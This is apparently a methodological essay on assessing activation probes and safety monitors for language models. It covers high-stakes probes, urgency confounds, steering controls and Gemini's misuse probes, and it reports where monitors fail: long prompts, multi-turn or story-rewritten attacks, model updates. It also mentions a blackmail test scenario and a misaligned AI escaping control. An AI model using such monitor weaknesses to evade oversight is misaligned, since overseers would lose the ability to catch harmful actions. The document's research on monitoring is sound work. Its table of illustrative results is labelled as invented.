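A detector that reads a feature the model relies on to solve a task might transfer better than one that reads features that only correlate with success. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea by predicting when an 8-billion-parameter Llama model would answer correctly. One of the five tasks asks whether an item's price falls within a given range, and some of the unfamiliar inputs replace the dollar sign with a lira sign.

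They first used swaps to find the part of the activations that carries a key step in the solution, such as whether the price is above the lower limit. For each new question, they inserted this part into the model's runs on other questions it had answered correctly, and checked how often the output then matched the model's answer to the new question. A frequent match suggests that the model reached the new answer by its usual method. With the lira sign, this procedure predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.856, compared with at most 0.631 for the model's own confidence and 0.627 for a probe on the last token of the prompt. It was the best method in 8 of the 10 unfamiliar settings.

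That comparison varies the procedure as well as the features. Huang and colleagues also trained the same kind of linear probe on different parts of the activations, which is a fairer test of the features. The table gives averages of the AUROCs they report.

| What the probe reads | Familiar inputs | Unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Features that swaps showed to be causal | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| The last token of the prompt | 0.88 | 0.71 |
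| Activations outside the causal features | 0.73 | 0.68 |

The first two probes were almost equally good on familiar inputs, but the one that read causal features lost less accuracy on unfamiliar ones. Its advantage came entirely from six of the ten settings. In the other four, the two probes' AUROCs differed by at most 0.002, probably because the last token also contained the causal features.

The results may not extend to other detectors, because whether a model answers correctly depends directly on how it works out the answer. Whether a user's message is harmful, for example, doesn't depend on the model at all. Even in these experiments, some features in early layers strongly affected the answer but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

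In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, Fomin, David and LeVi report less encouraging results for monitors meant to catch a harmful action before an AI agent takes it. In one of their three tests, they steered the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 along its directions for emotions, in a scenario where it could use a tool to commit blackmail. The directions had recognisable meanings, and steering with them affected behaviour. But comparisons with steering along directions for cats, weather, sports and geography weakened the evidence that the effect was specific to emotions.

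Directions for unrelated concepts, such as cats, are a stricter control than random directions. A random direction may have little to do with anything the model computes, while the cat direction represents a concept the model has learned. If adding the cat direction changes the rate of blackmail about as much as adding the anger direction, the change may reflect a general disturbance to the model rather than an effect specific to anger.

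Fomin and colleagues' other two tests didn't depend on steering. In the first, a direction separated a fine-tuned Qwen model from its original version with an AUROC of 1.000, but its score never crossed the alarm threshold in 342 cases where the model continued an unsafe sequence that the researchers had started. In the second, a Llama model's activations revealed the subject of a prompt almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe for future behaviour reached 0.801, but its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points higher than always guessing the more common outcome. When it was trained on one subject and tested on another, it did no better than the baseline in five of six cases.

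The two studies are compatible. Huang and colleagues worked on tasks where they already knew at least part of how the model computes its answer, so they could test whether a swap produced the particular answer they predicted. Fomin and colleagues started with directions that had a plausible meaning and looked for a broad change in behavior. A developer who wants a causal feature for a lie detector is usually in the same position as Fomin and colleagues, because nobody has yet worked out the steps that lead a language model to lie. Until someone does, a steering effect is a good reason to study a direction further, but the detector still has to pass tests on new cases of lying.

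## A full assessment, step by step: the high-stakes probe

McKenzie and colleagues presented their high-stakes probe at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. The probe scores whether a conversation suggests that a language model's answers could have serious consequences, for example when a user asks for medical advice. It is a good case for a full assessment because its test data were unusually varied and the researchers ran several of the necessary checks themselves.

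### Training data, test data and results

GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 training messages in two steps. It first described pairs of situations in the same field, one high-stakes and one low-stakes. In the high-stakes half of one pair, a teacher and her students discover that a chemical plant is polluting the sea. In the low-stakes half, another teacher's class loses interest in composting. GPT-4o then wrote a message for each situation, keeping the language, tone, style and approximate length the same within each pair. It also rated the stakes of every message from 1 to 10, and the researchers dropped messages rated 4 to 7 or rated with low confidence.

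The probe reads the activations of Llama 3.3 70B at layer 31 of 80. If hₜ is the activation vector for token t, the score is

score = Σₜ aₜ(v·hₜ), where aₜ = exp(q·hₜ) / Σᵤ exp(q·hᵤ).

The learned vector v scores each token for high stakes, and q determines how much that token counts. In one request about a signal jammer, "jammer" scored high, but the probe gave more weight to "research" and "purposes" and classified the request as low-stakes.

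| Test set | Content | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | Conversations with a chatbot, including harmful requests | 2,984 |
| Aya Redteaming | Prompts in several languages meant to elicit harmful answers | 1,513 |
| ToolACE | Synthetic conversations in which an AI uses tools | 734 |
| MT Samples | Doctors' reports | 604 |
| Mental Health | Social media posts | 540 |
| MTS Dialog | Conversations between doctors and patients | 86 |

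GPT-4o labelled the test sets too, and the researchers again dropped ambiguous cases and made half of each set high-stakes. The probe's mean AUROC was 0.916, compared with over 0.99 on new synthetic messages. Asking Llama 3.3 70B whether a conversation was high-stakes gave 0.929, although another table in the paper lists 0.970. Fine-tuned and prompted models with 1 billion parameters did worse than the probe. The probe used about a millionth of the computation of language-model monitors with similar scores. With the threshold set to flag 1% of low-stakes conversations, the probe caught 43% of high-stakes ones and the best language-model monitor caught 55%.

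### The claim at its proper strength

These results support a performance claim, which is only one of the four kinds distinguished earlier. On these six collections, the probe usually scores conversations that GPT-4o rated 8 to 10 above those GPT-4o rated 1 to 3. Real traffic also contains the middling cases the researchers removed, and high-stakes conversations rarely make up half of it. If one conversation in 1,000 were high-stakes, a monitor with the probe's 43% true positive rate and 1% false positive rate would catch about 4 of the 10 high-stakes conversations in every 10,000 and raise about 100 false alarms.

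The claim has to mention GPT-4o because GPT-4o wrote the training messages and labelled all the data. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may have learned GPT-4o's interpretation of "high-stakes". When they labelled 20 examples from each test set by hand, they agreed with GPT-4o 87% of the time and with one another 78% of the time. On Aya Redteaming they agreed with one another only 58% of the time, so the correct score for many of those prompts is unclear.

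### Which rivals the researchers controlled for

| Rival feature | Control in the training data | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Medical or legal subject | Both halves of a pair come from the same field | Specific subjects, such as pollution and composting, still differ |
| Urgency | None, apart from removing some telltale words | High-stakes messages may simply sound more urgent |
| Formal tone | Casual and very polite messages in both classes | Legal or official wording |
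| Length | Four lengths, the same for both halves of a pair | A link between length and stakes in the test sets |
| Signs of distress | Anxious or pleading messages in both classes | Distress that comes from the situation itself |
| GPT-4o's idea of high stakes | None | Cases where GPT-4o and informed people disagree |

The test results rule out the possibility that the probe only recognises medical subjects. Every example in MT Samples and MTS Dialog is medical, so such a probe would score about 0.5 on both. Even with perfect scores on the other four sets, its mean would be 5/6 ≈ 0.83, well below the observed 0.916.

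The researchers also trained the probe on messages with one tone, length, language or style and tested it on the others, and found no significant effect on accuracy. This is good evidence that the probe does not depend on any of these features within the synthetic data. It doesn't show whether the probe depends on urgency, which they did not vary separately from stakes. GPT-4o built some of the pairs around the need for an immediate emergency response, so in those pairs urgency and high stakes probably went together.

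One of the researchers' own examples gives good reason to suspect that the probe responds to urgency. The probe gave a high score to a message from a user who had collected a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" and wondered whether this was wrong. When the researchers deleted "emergency", the score fell below the threshold. The probe also did worse than almost every language-model monitor on the Mental Health posts, where it flagged short remarks such as "What's the schedule?" The researchers could not explain why it did poorly on this set overall.

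The variety of the test sets is also weaker evidence than it seems. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained high-stakes probes on one kind of conversation and tested them on others, using four of the same six collections. The AUROC across kinds was 0.98 for synthetic conversations and 0.87 for real ones. This could mean that a model represents stakes similarly in clinical and chatbot conversations, or that a feature that accompanies high stakes, such as urgency, is present in all four collections. In either case, success on the four collections doesn't count as passing four independent tests.

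### The surface baseline

McKenzie and colleagues trained a classifier on word frequencies in the same synthetic messages, and it did much worse than the probe on the test sets. This check matters because a similar classifier was 88.9% accurate on the training data, using words such as "crisis" and "whiskers". A stricter baseline would add conversation length, number of turns, punctuation and sentence embeddings. The developer should report this baseline's AUROC on each test set and the share of high-stakes conversations it catches at a 1% false positive rate.

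In Checkervarty's work, probes trained directly on each of the four shared collections had a mean AUROC of 0.981. This gives an approximate ceiling, although those probes were used on a different model, Gemma 3 27B. If the stricter baseline scored 0.70, the high-stakes probe would cover (0.916 − 0.70)/(0.981 − 0.70) = 77% of the gap between the baseline and the ceiling. If the baseline scored 0.85, it would cover 50%.

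### A conflict set made of matched messages

To separate stakes from urgency, a developer could write four messages about each of 200 subjects, as in this example.

| | Calm | Urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | My toddler swallowed an apple pip earlier and seems fine. Should I do anything? | Please help me right now! My toddler has swallowed an apple pip! |
| Grave | My toddler swallowed a button battery earlier and seems fine. Should I do anything? | Please help me right now! My toddler has swallowed a button battery! |

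The 200 urgent trivial messages and 200 calm grave ones form the conflict set. Each column contains matched pairs of messages that differ in stakes but not in urgency. Comparing messages within a row shows how much urgency changes the score when the stakes stay the same. People should write the messages so that the probe isn't tested on more of GPT-4o's prose. Specialists should label them, because a layperson, like the probe, could misclassify a calm question about a swallowed battery as low-stakes.

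For a probe that ranks m positive and n negative examples at random, the standard error of the AUROC is

√[(m + n + 1)/(12mn)].

With 200 of each, the standard error is 0.029, so chance alone would rarely move the AUROC more than 0.06 from 0.5. With 50 of each, the margin would be 0.11. Legal wording and distress need similar sets, perhaps with fewer subjects at first. In *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs*, Blandfort and Graham (2025) had language models search for the probe's mistakes. They found that it flags some trivial matters in legal wording and misses some serious ones described in bland terms. Because the models searched for errors, the results show that these weaknesses exist but not how often they matter in ordinary traffic.

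*Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) makes matched pairs in another way, by keeping a document fixed and changing only the sentence that explains what the user wants it for. However, the study's high-stakes uses include clinical resources and official reports, so its pairs could not separate stakes from formality.

### One informative intervention

Showing that Llama uses information about stakes requires an intervention. The developer could add the probe's vector v to the activations while the model reads calm, trivial requests. Each request would end by asking whether the user should take a quick answer now or wait a day for a carefully checked one. The edit should make the model recommend the checked answer more often if v represents stakes, and the quick answer more often if v represents urgency. As controls, the developer could make equally large edits along a direction for urgency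 and a direction for an unrelated subject, such as gardening.

Published steering experiments are less specific. Cahyono and Subramanian (2025), in *Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?*, computed a high-stakes direction from 100 prompts and added it to a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. The answers became more cautious, but one was also off topic. When asked whether to go for a walk or stretch, the model advised thinking carefully before buying a laptop.

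Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, used McKenzie and colleagues' training data and an 8-billion-parameter Llama. While the model read real low-stakes conversations, they added to its activations twice the average difference between high-stakes and low-stakes activations. When asked whether a conversation was high-stakes, the model shifted towards "yes" by 1.34 times the normal gap between the two classes. The gravity of its own replies, rated by a language-model judge on a scale of 1 to 10, rose only slightly, from 1.67 to 2.38, while their coherence fell from 6.21 to 3.92. On synthetic messages, the same edit raised gravity from 4.08 to 7.54. The direction therefore affects how the model classifies a conversation, but these results don't show whether a direction for urgency would have the same effect, because all the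 directions they compared came from high-stakes probes.

### Two possible outcomes

Nobody has published results for the conflict set or the choice between a quick and a checked answer, so the numbers in the next table are invented. The middle rows use the earlier formula for mixed detectors. The "mostly stakes" probe weights stakes at 0.8 and urgency at 0.2, and the "mostly urgency" probe weights stakes at 0.4 and urgency at 0.6. The noise has a standard deviation of 1.03, which makes both probes score 0.916 when stakes and urgency agree. The threshold flags 10% of calm, trivial messages.

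| Test (invented results) | Mostly stakes | Mostly urgency |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC where stakes and urgency agree | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| Stricter surface baseline on the six test sets | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| AUROC on the conflict set | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| Matched pairs ranked correctly | 86% | 71% |
| Urgent trivial messages flagged | 19% | 46% |
| Urgent grave messages caught | 75% | 75% |
| Calm grave messages caught | 61% | 31% |
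| Change in how often the model recommends the checked answer | +20 points | −12 points |

A probe that detected only urgency would score 0.08 on the conflict set, so a score of 0.80 would be strong evidence against that explanation. The developer could then say that the probe follows stakes more than urgency, but that urgent wording nearly doubles the false alarms. Other explanations, including that the probe follows GPT-4o's idea of high stakes, would still need their own tests.

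In the "mostly urgency" case, the published AUROC would still be correct, and the probe would still be useful wherever grave messages usually sound urgent. But the developer would have to stop calling it a detector of high stakes and warn users that it misses 69% of grave questions asked calmly. Adding urgent trivial messages to the training data as matched negatives, and calm grave messages as positives, might repair the probe. The repaired probe would need to be tested on a new conflict set written by different people.

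### Does it matter what a working monitor tracks?

An operator could reply that a monitor only has to work, and that nobody needs to know what it tracks. McKenzie and colleagues' results partly support this. Adding 32 labelled conversations from the setting where the probe will be used raised its mean AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and adding 256 raised it above 0.97. An operator can do this in an afternoon without any theory of what the probe has learned.

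Google's experience with Gemini is a good test of this view. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks, most of them only on short prompts. They then tested the probes on attacks hidden in very long prompts full of code. Comparable harmless prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
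|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe that averages over tokens | 14% | 99% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10% | 88% | 0% |
| Redesigned attention probe | 9% | 3% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 9% | 1% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 9% | 6% | 0.7% |

Averaging explains much of the failure. Suppose each token of an attack scores 5 and every other token scores −1. A prompt with 50 tokens of each kind averages 2, but a prompt of 900,000 tokens with the same 50 attack tokens averages almost exactly −1. The redesigned probe takes the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens, which is 5 in both cases. Taking a maximum can also cause false alarms, because a long harmless prompt has many more chances to produce a high score. One variant, which used only the highest-scoring token for each of its components, flagged 44% of harmless long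 prompts.

Retraining on long prompts also solved the problem but made training 22 times as expensive. The researchers got their best results by having a probe decide the clear cases and send the uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted as a classifier. This combination had a lower error rate than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide. Informed by these findings, Google has since deployed probes against misuse in Gemini.

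This history partly supports the operator. The engineers found a failure by measuring it and fixed it without first establishing what their probes tracked. Knowing that might not have helped, because the redesigned probe worked on long prompts after training only on short ones, which suggests that the signal in individual tokens was still present in long prompts. The engineers needed to understand how the probe combined tokens. But they found the problem only because they thought of long prompts and could produce long attacks to test. The redesigned probe still missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns and 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories.

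### When measured reliability is enough

Measured reliability is enough to justify using the probe, even if the operator doesn't know what it tracks, when the operator knows the traffic, has a second check and measures again regularly. For known traffic, a random sample with accurate labels directly estimates how often the probe is wrong. A hospital that uses the high-stakes probe only to decide which messages a nurse reads first doesn't need to know whether the probe tracks stakes or urgency if the hospital has measured how many grave messages end up at the bottom of the queue.

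A second check works best against false alarms. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that putting a probe before a large classifier cut costs more than tenfold without much loss of performance, but they warn that the large classifier never receives anything the probe passes as safe. In the "mostly urgency" case, even a perfect second check would leave 69% of calm grave messages undetected, so an operator also has to label a random sample of the conversations the probe did not flag.

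The operator has to repeat such samples because a failing monitor gives no warning. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) notes that a classifier whose accuracy falls from 95% to 80% produces no error signal until someone supplies correct labels. Changes to the monitored model can cause a similar problem because activation monitors are tied to one version of a model, as *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) observes. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) finds that fine-tuning a model for safety changes a probe's results at a fixed threshold more than a comparable amount of general fine-tuning does. The operator should therefore measure again even after updates meant to make the model safer.

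The probe's content matters when the operator cannot measure reliability in the situation of interest. If a new kind of user asks high-stakes questions calmly, a probe that detects stakes should keep working, while one that detects urgency will fail before anyone has labelled the new messages. Reliability on rare events is hard to measure even in familiar traffic. If a random sample of 3,000 unflagged conversations contains no misses, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is about 3/3,000, or 0.1%. With a million unflagged conversations a day, that limit allows 1,000 daily misses, which is unacceptable if one of them could be catastrophic.

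Claims about what a model believes also depend on the probe's content. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that future probes might detect situations that are high-stakes for a misaligned AI itself, such as an opportunity to escape its developers' control. No one has a labelled sample of such situations. If a probe trained on users' emergencies raised an alarm in one, that would be weak evidence unless we had good reason to think the probe detects the model's own assessment of the stakes rather than the urgency of the text.

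### Wording for each grade of evidence

A developer can adapt the sentences below by replacing the letters with results. The published evidence for the high-stakes probe supports the wording for transfer alone. It also supports the wording for a surface baseline, if that wording mentions only word frequencies.

| Evidence | Suggested wording |
|---|---|
| Transfer alone | "On six collections labelled by GPT-4o, the probe ranked high-stakes conversations above low-stakes ones with a mean AUROC of 0.916. We do not know whether it follows stakes or something that accompanies them." |
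| Transfer well above a surface baseline | "A classifier that saw only wording and length scored X on the same data. The probe uses something that this classifier did not learn." |
| A passed conflict set | "Where stakes and urgency disagreed, the probe followed stakes, with an AUROC of X. Urgent wording raised false alarms from Y% to Z%. We have not tested other rivals." |
| An intervention with controls | "Editing activations along the probe's direction changed the model's recommendations as higher stakes would, and as greater urgency would not. The model can use this information. This does not measure the probe's errors." |
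| Measured reliability in use | "In a random sample of last month's traffic, the probe caught X of Y high-stakes conversations and flagged Z% of the rest. These figures apply to this threshold, this traffic and this version of the model." |
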